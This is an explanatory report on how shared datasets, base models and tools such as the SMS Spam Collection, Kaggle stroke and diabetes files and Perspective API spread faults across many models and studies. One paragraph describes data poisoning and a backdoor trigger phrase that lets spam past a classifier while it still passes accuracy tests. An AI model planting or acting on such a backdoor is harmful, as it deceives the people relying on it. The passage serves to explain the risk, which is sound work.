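# Supply-chain and data-quality risks of machine-learning models built on shared components

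## How models come to share data, labels and base models

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Few developers build one from scratch, which requires many examples, a correct answer for each, training software and a lot of computing power. Most start with datasets, labels, partly trained models and software packages that other people have published, then add their own work. Each borrowed part is called an upstream component, and the model built from it is a downstream model. Because thousands of developers borrow the same few parts, a fault in one part can spread to many models, and their operators often cannot tell where it came from.

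### The parts of one spam classifier

Suppose a phone company wants to separate spam from ordinary text messages (which spam researchers call "ham"). It needs a task-specific classifier, a usually small model that assigns each input to one of a few fixed categories. A user named mrm8488 offers one, *bert-tiny-finetuned-sms-spam-detection*, on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for exchanging models. It has 4.39 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and an accuracy of 98%. Its documentation is two lines long, and an undated count put its downloads at 36,283 in one month.

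The company's developer would start with a base model, not with text messages. A base model is one that someone trains once on broad data and many users then adapt. The classic example is BERT, from 2018, which Google trained to predict a missing word from the rest of the sentence (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, 2021). The missing word was itself the correct answer, so nobody had to label the data. The developer then fine-tunes the base model, which means she continues training it on a smaller dataset for one particular use. Because fine-tuning adjusts the model's existing numbers, faults from the earlier training can survive.

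Developers can also transfer what one model has learned to another by distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DistilBERT is a smaller student of BERT. The *sms-spam* model on Hugging Face is a version of DistilBERT that someone fine-tuned on text messages, so it is two steps removed from BERT. The uploader left the placeholder "More information needed" for both its intended uses and its training data.

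A base model also depends on the text its makers trained it on. If the developer picks ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, she can read about its training text in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), the paper that introduced the model. ModernBERT was trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly English, from web pages, code and scientific papers. Its tokenizer, which cuts text into those pieces, is a modified version of one from another model, OLMo. But she cannot look at the text itself. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) notes that ModernBERT's makers give no access to it, and so had to imitate the recipe with public data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* says that where neither data nor code is open, "upstream development decisions become the defaults downstream".

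Next she needs labelled messages, so she uses inherited data, meaning examples or labels that a model's builder takes from someone else. The usual choice is the SMS Spam Collection, a set of 5,574 English texts from 2011. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues, 2026) found it to be the most used public dataset in the text-message fraud research it reviewed. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *SMS Spam Collection* (2012), the dataset's makers compiled it from four sources. They copied 425 spam messages by hand from Grumbletext, a British forum where phone users complained about spam. They drew 3,375 legitimate ("ham") messages at random from a corpus that the National University of Singapore had gathered, mostly from its own students, and took another 450 from a PhD thesis. They also added an older spam corpus of 1,324 messages.

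Most of these messages take their label from their source, with texts from complaints counted as spam and texts donated by volunteers counted as ham. This method takes little work and is mostly right, but much of the ham is in the English of Singaporean students and much of the spam came from British phones. A classifier could therefore score well partly by distinguishing Singaporean texts from British ones. Switching to another dataset would not necessarily help, because *On Detecting Messaging Abuse in Short Text Messages* (2014) traced the datasets behind earlier spam studies to the same Singapore corpus and the same forum.

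The developer could find most of this on the UCI page. Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from, who made it, when, how, and what has changed since. It becomes less complete with copying. The UCI page lists four sources and a licence that allows reuse with credit. The card for Hugging Face's copy of the same messages, *SMS Spam Collection Data Set*, gives the licence as "unknown", lists only the Singapore corpus as a source dataset, and leaves the entries for the annotators and their method empty.

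A developer who needs more than 5,574 messages can use a larger pool that has already been filtered. *An Empirical Analysis of SMS Scam Detection Systems* (2022) describes a "Super Dataset" of 53,286 messages. Its makers merged existing collections, then ran two language-detection programs written by other people, one after the other, to remove everything that was not English. If the programs mistake a short text in Singaporean slang for a foreign language, that text will be missing from the training data of every model built on the pool.

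The last shared component is the package that loads the others. Most developers use Transformers, a free library that was being installed more than 3 million times a day when Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) announced its fifth version. About 750,000 published models worked with it then, and Hugging Face's *Transformers* puts the number at over a million.

The finished classifier can itself be reused. Other users have fine-tuned mrm8488's model twice, and Microsoft lists it in its Azure AI catalogue as *mrm8488-bert-tiny-finetuned-sms-spam-detection*. Spark NLP, a different software library, imported its *bert sequence classifier sms spam en* (2021) from Hugging Face. That model is also a BERT-Tiny spam classifier trained on the same messages. Long lines of descent are common on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped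 1.86 million models there and found one IBM base model with 146 descendants over five generations. Only 67% of all the models had a model card, the standard documentation page, and cards tended to get shorter from parent to child. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of adaptation from their origin.

### Why builders share parts

The most obvious reason for sharing is cost. Collecting and labelling data is slow, and *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) points out that shared datasets let rich institutions pay for the data while everyone else can still take part in research. Cost matters even more for base models. A small firm can fine-tune BERT-Tiny on a few thousand messages, but it could not pay to train a model on 2 trillion tokens.

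Reusing existing parts also tends to produce better models, sometimes unexpectedly. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) trained language models on 9 billion tokens of open Icelandic text and compared 30 models under one protocol. Its largest model, trained from scratch, beat the older IceBERT on all eleven tasks. Starting that model from the weights of Ettin, which was trained on English and code, improved it further and gave it the best average of all 30 models on every ranked task. Ettin is the open imitation of ModernBERT from *Seq vs Seq*, so the Icelandic model depends on a recipe that another group had to reconstruct.

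Teams also share test data so that they can compare their methods. If two teams test on the same messages, any difference in their scores comes from their methods. Koch and colleagues credit shared benchmarks with much of the field's speed, since researchers can agree on what counts as progress without waiting for slower forms of review.

Developers have good reasons to share components, and these reasons lead them to the same few. Koch and colleagues measured how unevenly research communities spread their work over the available datasets, on a scale from 0 (equal use of all) to 1 (everyone uses one). The median community scored 0.60 in 2020, and concentration had risen since 2015, though less so in language processing. In research on educational data, *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) found that 67.4% of the datasets came from earlier publications. Model downloads are even more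 concentrated. According to Hugging Face (2026), the top 200 models, 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of downloads.

Spam detection systems have come to share data without anyone planning it. Pritom and colleagues list 24 of these systems and the data each used. Ten used the SMS Spam Collection directly. Five used a 2022 dataset that appears separate, but 4,753 of its 5,971 messages are also in the collection. One used a later version of the Super Dataset, which also includes the collection. In total, 16 of the 24 systems used data that came at least partly from the collection.

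### Three ways a part can go wrong

Some datasets contain unintentional errors from the start. SpamHunter, a tool that gathers spam from screenshots on Twitter, produced a dataset in which about 5% of the messages are not spam. *Clues in Tweets* (2022), which introduced the tool, reports that the main cause was screenshots showing both spam and innocent messages, all of which the software labeled as spam. A classifier trained on the uncorrected dataset learns those mistakes. Someone who reads a sample of the data carefully can find errors like these.

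A deliberately planted fault is harder to find than an accidental one because whoever planted it wants it to stay hidden. Data poisoning means deliberately adding harmful examples to the data a model will learn from. Grumbletext was a public forum, so a prankster could in principle have posted a bank's genuine warnings there as spam, and later classifiers would have learned to block them. A subtler attacker would plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a spam filter could let through spam containing a certain odd phrase but otherwise work normally. The usual accuracy test would not detect this unless the test messages happened to contain the phrase.

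A part that was fine when the developer took it may also change or vanish later. Pritom and colleagues note that the older spam corpus inside the SMS Spam Collection is now obsolete, so developers may be unable to check the 1,324 messages taken from it against their origin. Software changes faster, and version 5 of Transformers is dropping support for TensorFlow and Flax, two of the three frameworks it used to run on, leaving only PyTorch. A company that built its spam filter on TensorFlow has to stay on an old version of Transformers or rebuild, although its model and data have not changed. Keeping copies and recording version numbers helps with this problem, but inspecting the data does not.

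### Ten classifiers with the same accuracy

When models share a component, a fault in it can make many of them fail together. Correlated failure means that several models fail on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. A small calculation shows how much correlated failure can vary between groups of models with identical test scores.

Ten companies each run a spam classifier, and each classifier gets 5% of messages wrong. If the errors are independent, the share of messages that all ten get wrong is

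0.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000000000001,

or about one message in ten trillion. Now let all ten classifiers inherit a fault that makes every one of them fail on the same 4% of messages. For each to keep its overall error rate of 5%, it must also fail on a fraction *x* of the other 96%, where 0.04 + 0.96*x* = 0.05. That gives *x* ≈ 0.0104, or 1.04%. If these remaining errors are independent, the share of messages that all ten get wrong is

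0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104¹⁰ ≈ 0.04.

With the shared fault, all the classifiers misclassify the same 40,000 out of a million messages. If their errors were independent, there would almost certainly be no message that they all got wrong. A second classifier also loses most of its value as a check, because when one classifier gets a message wrong, the next has about an 80% chance of getting it wrong too, compared with 5% if their errors were independent.

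Each classifier is still 95% accurate in both cases, so a company that tests only its own product can't tell them apart, and neither can a regulator who records only an accuracy score for each of the ten. The difference appears only if someone runs all ten on the same messages and compares the results message by message. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) reports on a study that did this with commercial systems for text, images and speech and found that they failed together more often than expected by chance.

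A shared 4% could come from differences between older and newer messages. Only 14% of the spam messages in the SMS Spam Collection contain a web link, compared with 86% of the messages in SmishTank, a collection of fraudulent texts that users submitted more recently. Sixteen systems trained on the older messages might well misclassify the same new ones, though this is a guess until someone tests them side by side.

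### A hypothesis to be tested

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues generalized the guess into the component-sharing hypothesis, that deployed systems sharing components such as training data or base models will tend to fail the same people. This extends the idea of algorithmic monoculture, which in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) meant many decision-makers relying on one algorithm and now also covers models that only have some components in common. To test the hypothesis, they divided the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if errors were independent, so a ratio of 1 means no excess joint failure. The ratio is about 400 billion for the ten classifiers with the shared fault, mostly because the expected rate is so small with ten models. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio, while sharing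 base models raised it only sometimes, depending on how the developer adapted them.

So the hypothesis does not hold automatically, and the reverse inference is weaker still, since models can fail together without having a part in common. The classic evidence comes from an experiment that predates these models. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-warning program separately and told them not to discuss it. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. Several students had independently misunderstood the same bit of geometry. The students did share a specification, but Knight and Leveson did not think it was to blame.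 In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that small differences in how the programmers worked would have done little to prevent the shared failures.

This weakens the case for having everyone build their own components. Ten private datasets may contain the same misunderstandings, and each has only its owner to look for them. A shared dataset can justify more careful work than any single user would fund. For the Super Dataset, more than 47,000 messages were labelled by hand under written rules, and everyone who uses the dataset benefits from that work. Corrections also spread to users as faults do, provided the users update.

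Checking whether a base model was trained on test data requires a published record of its training data. *Verdict* (2026), a classifier built on ModernBERT, could have started from versions that others had already fine-tuned. The published list of training tasks for those versions included two of the tests used to evaluate *Verdict*, so its main runs for those tests started from the plain ModernBERT instead. No such list was available for ModernBERT itself, whose 2 trillion training tokens are unpublished.

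## Two Kaggle datasets behind 125 disease-prediction studies

The makers of the SMS Spam Collection recorded where its messages came from, though later copies lost part of that record. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia, found two medical datasets on Kaggle with no record of where their data came from. He was looking for data for his research on clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of a disease from facts such as age, weight and blood sugar. Kaggle is a Google-owned website where users upload datasets for others to download. It hosts over 550,000 datasets and has 28 million users, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*.

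In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) identified 125 published studies, from 32 countries, that had built prediction models on one of two datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. (They had reported 124 in their February preprint.) They chose these datasets because both were large, public and widely used in peer-reviewed research, yet had no clear origin. Because they selected the datasets partly for this flaw, their results don't show how common such datasets are. Adrian Barnett, the statistician who supervises Gibson, is planning an audit of 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether the team was "just unlucky".

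### A score of zero out of nine

Both datasets are tables. The stroke dataset has 5,110 rows, each supposedly a patient, with columns such as body mass index, smoking status and whether the person had a stroke. Gibson's team judged the documentation of both datasets using a checklist of what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model. *TRIPOD+AI statement*, by Collins, Moons and colleagues, had updated the checklist from a 2015 version to cover machine learning. Gary Collins is also an author of the Kaggle study. The team applied nine items about the data's origin, such as who collected them, when, where, why and how. Both datasets scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026).

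A zero means only that the documentation is missing. A hospital that uploaded genuine patient records without explaining them would also score zero. The evidence of fabrication is in the rows of data. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that the datasets contained thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values. Real medical records usually have gaps, because staff skip measurements and patients miss appointments. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026) quotes a *Nature* report that such oddities led Barnett's team to suspect fabrication.

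Neither sign is conclusive. An uploader may have deleted the incomplete rows, and two real patients can look identical in a table with few columns and rounded values. A record of how the data were collected and cleaned would show whether they are real, but none exists. The published study therefore concludes that nobody can verify the data's authenticity and that nobody should use them to inform research or practice, though it does not call them fake.

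### Bangladesh, the WHO or McKinsey

Several papers gave a source for the stroke data anyway. Retraction Watch found two that mentioned clinics in Bangladesh and one that credited "prestigious healthcare organizations" such as the WHO. Another named clinical volunteers, and another named the electronic health records of McKinsey & Company, a management consultancy. These papers all used the same file, so most of the accounts must be wrong.

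Barnett thinks most of these authors were "clearly lying". The contradictions alone don't prove that, because an author may have repeated a guess from an earlier paper in good faith. Either way, a false origin does more harm than no stated origin, because a reader who sees "clinics in Bangladesh" has no reason to look further. One paper said the origin was unknown but still made clinical recommendations.

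The Medical Republic reported that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. Three models had evidence of use in clinical practice, all of it from the authors' own statements. One article said that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, which was a plan and not yet actual use. Another said that its model had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and in a third the authors said they were deploying theirs in a local heart clinic. Developers had built another 11 models into computer or phone tools. Two of those, both stroke-risk calculators, were still online when The Medical Republic reported on the study.

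One model is also cited in a medical-device patent belonging to the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California, though the citation doesn't show that the device runs the model. The team found no policy document that cited any of the studies.

Stroke classifiers are usually trained from scratch on the table alone, so no other data dilutes its faults. If the link between body weight and stroke in the table is made up, the model will learn that made-up link. In contrast, bad text messages are only part of what shapes a spam filter built on BERT, which already has some knowledge of English from earlier training.

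### Why the test scores looked good

Developers normally test a classifier by training it on part of a dataset and counting how many of the remaining rows it classifies correctly. Because all the rows come from the same file, a good score shows only that patterns in one part of the file hold in the rest. Suppose someone generates 5,000 imaginary patients with a formula in which the risk of stroke rises with age and blood sugar. A capable model will learn the formula from 4,000 of them and do well on the other 1,000, and it would score just as high if the formula were medically absurd.

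Duplicates make the score misleading even about the file. If a test row has a copy among the training rows, the model has already seen that patient together with the answer, and can succeed by memory. Let *d* be the share of test rows with such a copy, and *a* the model's accuracy on rows it has never seen. If the model always gets the copied rows right,

measured accuracy = *d* + (1 − *d*)*a*.

With 30% of test rows copied and a true accuracy of 70%, this gives 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79. The developer reports 79% for a model that will be right about 70% of new patients. (The numbers are only an illustration. The size of the effect in a real study depends on how many copies land on both sides of the split and on how well the model memorizes.)

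The same error can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a simpler model classifies 72% of new patients correctly but can't memorize individual rows. It also scores 72% on the copied rows, so the test ranks it seven points below a model that does worse on new patients. A paper that compares several algorithms on a file full of duplicates may therefore recommend whichever one memorizes best.

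Developers can also create near-copies themselves. Strokes are rare, so many developers "oversample", adding artificial stroke patients derived from the real ones until the numbers of patients with and without stroke are more even. If 50 of 1,000 patients had a stroke, balancing the groups takes 900 artificial patients, or 18 for each real one. A developer who does this before splitting the data will put records derived from the same patient in both the training and test sets. *Predicting stroke occurrence*, an analysis of an open stroke dataset, found more than nine published papers that made this mistake, some of them in prestigious journals. In that analysis, performance fell when the oversampling was done correctly.

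Removing duplicates and splitting the data first would repair these scores, but the models would still be tested on invented patients. Fixing that requires data from a separate source, and it can be hard to know whether a second dataset is really separate. The *Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset* (2026) on Mendeley Data, another public repository, also has columns for age, hypertension, heart disease and smoking status. Whether it is connected to the Kaggle file is unknown. If both came from the same source, a model trained on one and tested on the other would again be tested on data it had seen in training.

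In *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 169 studies that applied machine learning to kidney disease. Seventeen tested their models in another place or institution, and only four used an independent outside cohort or dataset. The reviewers judged the evaluation to be at high risk of bias in 164 studies.

Suleiman and colleagues also kept separate studies of the same data, but recorded whether each one used an independent group of patients or reused a public benchmark or an earlier cohort. Most reviews omit this information, and without it, 30 papers that each report 98% accuracy on one public file look like 30 confirmations, when they are closer to one result measured by 30 teams. Suleiman and colleagues point out that near-perfect scores can come from repeated work on small public benchmarks, while more varied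 groups of patients often give lower but more informative scores.

### The 25 other articles

When Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, one author, Naeem Ramzan, defended himself by citing 25 other articles that had used the same dataset. He wrote that the dataset "remains a commonly accepted resource for experimental evaluation". *Scientific Reports* retracted his paper in April 2026 because the authors couldn't provide information about the data's provenance or accuracy.

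Wide use would be good evidence of a dataset's quality if each earlier user had checked the data. The conflicting accounts of the stroke file's origin suggest that many had not. If every team trusted the one before it, 25 papers contain no more checking than the first, so their number gives the next author no further reason to trust the data. Developers have some excuse for relying on popularity, because it is a fair guide to many shared components. Bugs in a popular software package tend to be found because the program crashes or gives visibly wrong results. A fabricated table causes no such visible failures, and the models trained on it score well.

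Even criticism of a dataset can be used to justify training on it. In a new preprint in early July 2026, researchers justified their use of the stroke dataset by calling it "widely adopted" and saying that more than 100 research articles had used it. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that they took that figure from Barnett's own work, which had collected the articles to warn people off the data.

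Gibson and colleagues found citations of the models in 86 review articles. Barnett speaks of "a kind of laundering effect", since few readers of a review go back to the data behind each study. For example, ten of the articles included in *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a 2024 systematic review, used data from Kaggle, while three used electronic health records and two used disease registries. If several of the ten trained models on the same file, a reader who counts articles will overestimate how much evidence there is. Graham Walker, whose company MDCalc makes clinical calculators, said that each layer, from modellers to reviewers, assumed the previous one had done the work.

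### Kaggle's defence of synthetic data

Kaggle has a better argument. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that synthetic data, which a program generates, are "entirely legitimate" on the site, and that such datasets are for benchmarking and development, not primary evidence in medical research or decisions. The two datasets did not violate Kaggle's terms.

Students can learn to train a classifier on made-up patient data, and programmers can use it to check that software runs. Researchers can also be open about the data's limits. In *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, Keerthana and Hussain (2026) trained a neural network on 1,000 records from a public repository. They say they couldn't confirm whether the records came from real patients and that they treat them only as a benchmark. They mainly compared algorithms, and the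 network was 94.3% accurate, slightly below the 95.5% of a random forest, an older and simpler method.

But even a comparison of methods depends on how the data were produced. If a program generated the patients with simple cut-offs, such as "high risk above this level of blood sugar", methods that look for cut-offs will do well, and the ranking may not hold for hospital patients. Keerthana and Hussain also report that their file had no missing values, which is one of the things that made Gibson's team suspicious of the data they examined.

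A larger gap in the defence is that users need to know the data are synthetic. Kaggle leaves it to uploaders to describe the source of their data, and nobody has established whether the stroke and diabetes files are synthetic, real or a mixture. By contrast, the dataset in *A synthetic dataset for the exploration of survival and classification models* (Burns, Richardson and Driessens, 2024), which also concerns heart attack and stroke, has the word "synthetic" in its title and names the people who made it. *Who’s afraid of synthetic data?* goes further and proposes a card for each dataset that lists the real data behind it, the version of the program that generated it, its intended uses and its known limits.

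Kaggle told Gibson that it was working on ways to highlight synthetic data better. Barnett thinks its incentives work against this, because it rewards users who upload popular datasets with rankings and badges that they can put on a CV. If Kaggle's position is that such data are no basis for medical decisions, then it agrees with Gibson and colleagues about the studies that made clinical recommendations, though they disagree about who should have prevented those studies.

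### Chest X-rays, faces and fingerprints

The problem predates these two files and also affects images. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, no hospital had many chest scans of infected patients, so in 2020 and 2021 developers merged whatever public collections they could find. Michael Roberts and colleagues at Cambridge reviewed 62 of the resulting studies in 2021 and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. They called the merged collections "Frankenstein datasets". Some developers trained on one collection and tested on another without realizing that the two contained duplicate images. A popular source of pneumonia images for comparison contained only scans of children aged one to five, while most COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could score well by telling children from adults.

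The faults in a newer image dataset were visible to anyone who opened it. After their work on the two tables, Barnett and Gibson looked at a December 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports* about detecting strokes from photographs of faces. Part of its training data came from a Kaggle folder named "droopy". The uploader described it as 1,024 images of "different patients", but it included Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, George Clooney and Angelina Jolie, some of them more than once, as well as infants and many people with Bell's palsy. Doctors have to tell Bell's palsy, a usually temporary weakness of the facial nerve, apart from stroke, and a model that learns to label it as stroke would not help them do so.

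Sometimes the labels have no basis in the original data. Since 2023, more than a dozen papers have reported predicting a person's blood type from a fingerprint with high accuracy, using several Kaggle collections. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) reports that the prints in all of these collections appear to come from one older collection, which contains no information on blood type. Testing on a second Kaggle collection would therefore not have helped a team verify its result. Well-documented datasets such as ImageNet also contain labelling errors, but most of their labels are right.

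### Retracting papers and removing data

By 10 July 2026, QUT had counted seven retractions among articles that used the stroke and diabetes datasets. At least five were in *Scientific Reports*, whose retraction notices cite the data's unknown provenance as the reason. That leaves more than 110 of the 125 studies unretracted. Barnett and Gibson want an expression of concern on every one, and want the online tools taken down until someone can confirm where the data came from. They also recommended that Kaggle remove both datasets, but the stroke dataset was still available in late July.

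Barnett told Kaggle that the dataset of "droopy" images was "scientific nonsense", but Kaggle didn't remove it. He then traced four of the photographs, several apparently of a child, to an article in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. Kaggle removed the dataset only when the journal complained of copyright infringement. The page now shows an error message with no explanation, so a developer who returns to it can't learn what was wrong with the data. *Scientific Reports* retracted the stroke-detection paper on 29 June, but at least two other papers published in 2026 also used the images.

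Taking a dataset down doesn't remove its copies. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* describes a set of more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces, half of them labelled autistic. A retired engineer had downloaded them from websites about autism, and nobody could confirm any of the diagnoses. Kaggle had taken the set down by May 2022. The engineer put the files on Google Drive, and two other users posted what appear to be copies on Kaggle. Springer Nature began retracting papers only in November 2025, with 38 publications on its list. The Transmitter found at least 90 that cited some version of the data.

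Retraction can go faster when a dataset has a known owner who is paying attention. Lianne Wolsink noticed that three papers on lie detection from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, had used one of her public datasets, which contains no EEG recordings. Wolsink (2026) recounts in *Our dataset does not contain EEG data* that the decision to retract came three days after a public comment. Good documentation hadn't prevented the misuse, but she knew what the dataset contained and could say so.

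## Perspective API as the common measure of toxic language

Perspective API is a free online service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, that rates how toxic a piece of text is. An API lets one program use another, so users send in text and get numbers back without ever seeing the model itself. Researchers have used Perspective since 2017 to study hostility on social media, and later also to clean the training text of language models and to test what those models write. Unlike the stroke and diabetes data on Kaggle, whose creators could not be identified, Perspective has a known maker that published papers about its flaws, but its errors still spread throughout a research field. Jigsaw will switch the service off on 31 December 2026.

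### What a score of 0.8 means

Perspective scores each text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make people leave the conversation. The model was trained on millions of online comments labelled by human raters. If 6 out of 10 raters call a comment toxic, it should score 0.6, according to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023). *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) repeats an example from Jigsaw's documentation, in which "You are an idiot" scores 0.8 because 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic.

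In practice the scores are harder to interpret. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw adjusted them to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Most real discussions contain far fewer toxic comments. Suppose that in the half-toxic dataset, four toxic comments score 0.8 for every harmless one that does. If only one comment in ten is toxic, there are nine times as many harmless comments for each toxic one, so the ratio at that score becomes four toxic comments to nine harmless ones. Only 4/13, or 31%, of the comments scoring 0.8 would then be toxic.

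The raters who labeled the training comments used a broader definition of toxicity than the one Jigsaw publishes. Under the public definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away. The raters' instructions let them call a comment toxic for either reason alone, so friends insulting each other for fun could count. Jigsaw has not documented who the raters were. The model also scores comments without context, such as who is speaking to whom. It scores only the first 501 characters, so a threat at the end of a long post doesn't affect the score. The published documentation doesn't mention this limit.

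Most users want a yes or no, so they choose a cutoff score. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Bias*, put the usual cutoff at 0.5 to 0.7, while *Digital Guardians* (2025) cites a recommendation of 0.7 to 0.9 for research. A comment that scores 0.6 can therefore count as toxic in one study but not in another. *Digital Guardians* looked for hate speech in the comment sections of German newspapers and counted a comment as hateful if any of Perspective's scores passed the cutoff, so a comment could count as hate speech just for swearing.

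### Why 241 papers used it

Perspective launched in 2017, when online abuse was a public issue and Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. The service was free, responded within a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. The New York Times used a moderation tool built with Jigsaw, which made Perspective look trustworthy to researchers. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. Its popularity became another reason to use it, because researchers needed the same measure to compare new results with older ones, just as spam researchers need the same test messages.

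Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases for papers that use or study Perspective and found 241. They sorted them by what each paper used it for:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline to compare other classifiers with | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discourse | 50 |
| Filtering pretraining data | 29 |
| Critiques of Perspective | 18 |

Of these papers, 140 (61 + 50 + 29) used Perspective to measure toxicity, so its mistakes affected their results. The papers that used it as a baseline compared it with other labels, but where those labels came from Jigsaw's own rating scheme, good agreement showed only that Perspective had learned the scheme.

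The first author assigned the categories by hand, and a language model that repeated the task agreed on about 80% of them, so the split between categories is less certain than the total. The total is probably too low. Nogara and colleagues found more than 1,400 documents on Google Scholar that mentioned Perspective by January 2024, although many of those may not have used it.

### One sentence, three uses

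Take the sentence "I saw his ass yesterday". In African-American English it can simply mean "I saw him yesterday", with no insult to anyone. Suppose Perspective gives it 0.8, because the comments it learned from mostly used the word "ass" in insults. (The score is invented for the example, but Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective flags African-American English too often.)

A researcher who needs training data for a small toxicity classifier runs a million posts through Perspective, because hand-labelling them would take months. Posts that score above a cutoff of 0.7 get the label "toxic", and the new classifier learns that posts like them are toxic.

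Meanwhile, a company is preparing text for a language model. Pretraining is the first, broad stage of training, and the company wants no abuse in it, so it drops everything that Perspective scores above the cutoff. The sentence disappears from the corpus, along with many others in the same dialect. Google and DeepMind have both reported filtering text with Perspective, and Cohere has described a related method. (Filters that select text for its educational quality can remove harmless text in a similar way.)

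To test the finished language model, the company has it continue the beginnings of sentences and scores the results with Perspective. Perspective rates "I saw his ass yesterday" as more toxic than "I saw him yesterday". The filtered model was trained on less of the dialect, so it writes less of it and gets a better score. The company concludes that the filter worked. Some of the improvement is probably real, because the filter also removed actual abuse, but the company can't tell how much from Perspective's scores.

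The small classifier benefits from the same circular evaluation, in which one tool supplies both the training labels and the test labels. If the test contains 1,000 harmless sentences in the dialect and Perspective wrongly labels 200 of them toxic, a classifier that copies Perspective exactly scores 100%. A classifier that correctly passes all 1,000 disagrees with Perspective on 200 and scores 80%, even though it is more accurate. Anyone who sees only the scores will take its 200 correct answers for mistakes, and people can discover the error only by reading the sentences.

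*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compared automatic toxicity scores with human ratings. Its language models continued tweets written in African-American English and in the English of white Americans. After filtering, the automatic scores fell for both dialects but stayed much higher for the African-American prompts. But human raters, who judged 100 samples for each model and dialect, found similar levels of toxicity in the two.

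Detoxified models also get worse at African-American English. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), crowdworkers rated the models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect. Every detoxification method reduced toxicity, but the models wrote worse text after African-American prompts and were more likely to change the subject. The study itself used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from its material, so it left out harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly flagged, even though it was studying the effects of such mistakes.

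Swearing seems to cause many of the false alarms. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) collected comments that Perspective scored high but few people found toxic. Profanity appeared in 82% of them, including "Damn cultural colloquialisms being all complicated and stuff". Perspective also missed attacks that people found toxic, including a call to fight racism by targeting only white people.

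How much the loop amplifies such errors is unknown. Hartmann and colleagues say their case for the loop rests on qualitative evidence and their literature search. A filter's errors may also matter less in a large corpus if enough of the dialect survives for the model to learn it.

### Half the toxic prompts disappear

Jigsaw sometimes replaced the model behind Perspective with a newer one, often without telling users, who could not go back to the old version. This makes scores from different years hard to compare. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of about 100,000 sentence openings for testing language models. The dataset's creators had published Perspective scores for the openings in 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February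 2023, about 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 from non-toxic to toxic. They report a net fall of 49% in toxic openings, but their exact counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

Many of the changes were improvements. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 in 2020 to 0.02, and a sentence about an Indonesian football club named Semen Padang went from 0.87 to 0.01. Some prompts with strong obscenities, which the old version had missed, now scored high. The new version was better for users who only needed to score current comments.

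Researchers compared new scores with ones from older versions of Perspective, which can be misleading. Suppose a 2020 paper reported that a language model produced toxic text in 30% of tests, and a 2023 paper reports 25% for a new method. If the 2023 version of Perspective would have given the old model 24%, the new method is slightly worse, even though the reported scores suggest an improvement.

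HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, scored each language model's toxicity with Perspective API when the model joined and kept the result. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' stored outputs in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old and covered 37 models. On its main toxicity measure, 13 models got a different value and 24 changed rank, so at least 11 changed rank only because other models' values had changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd. The least toxic models mostly kept their places.

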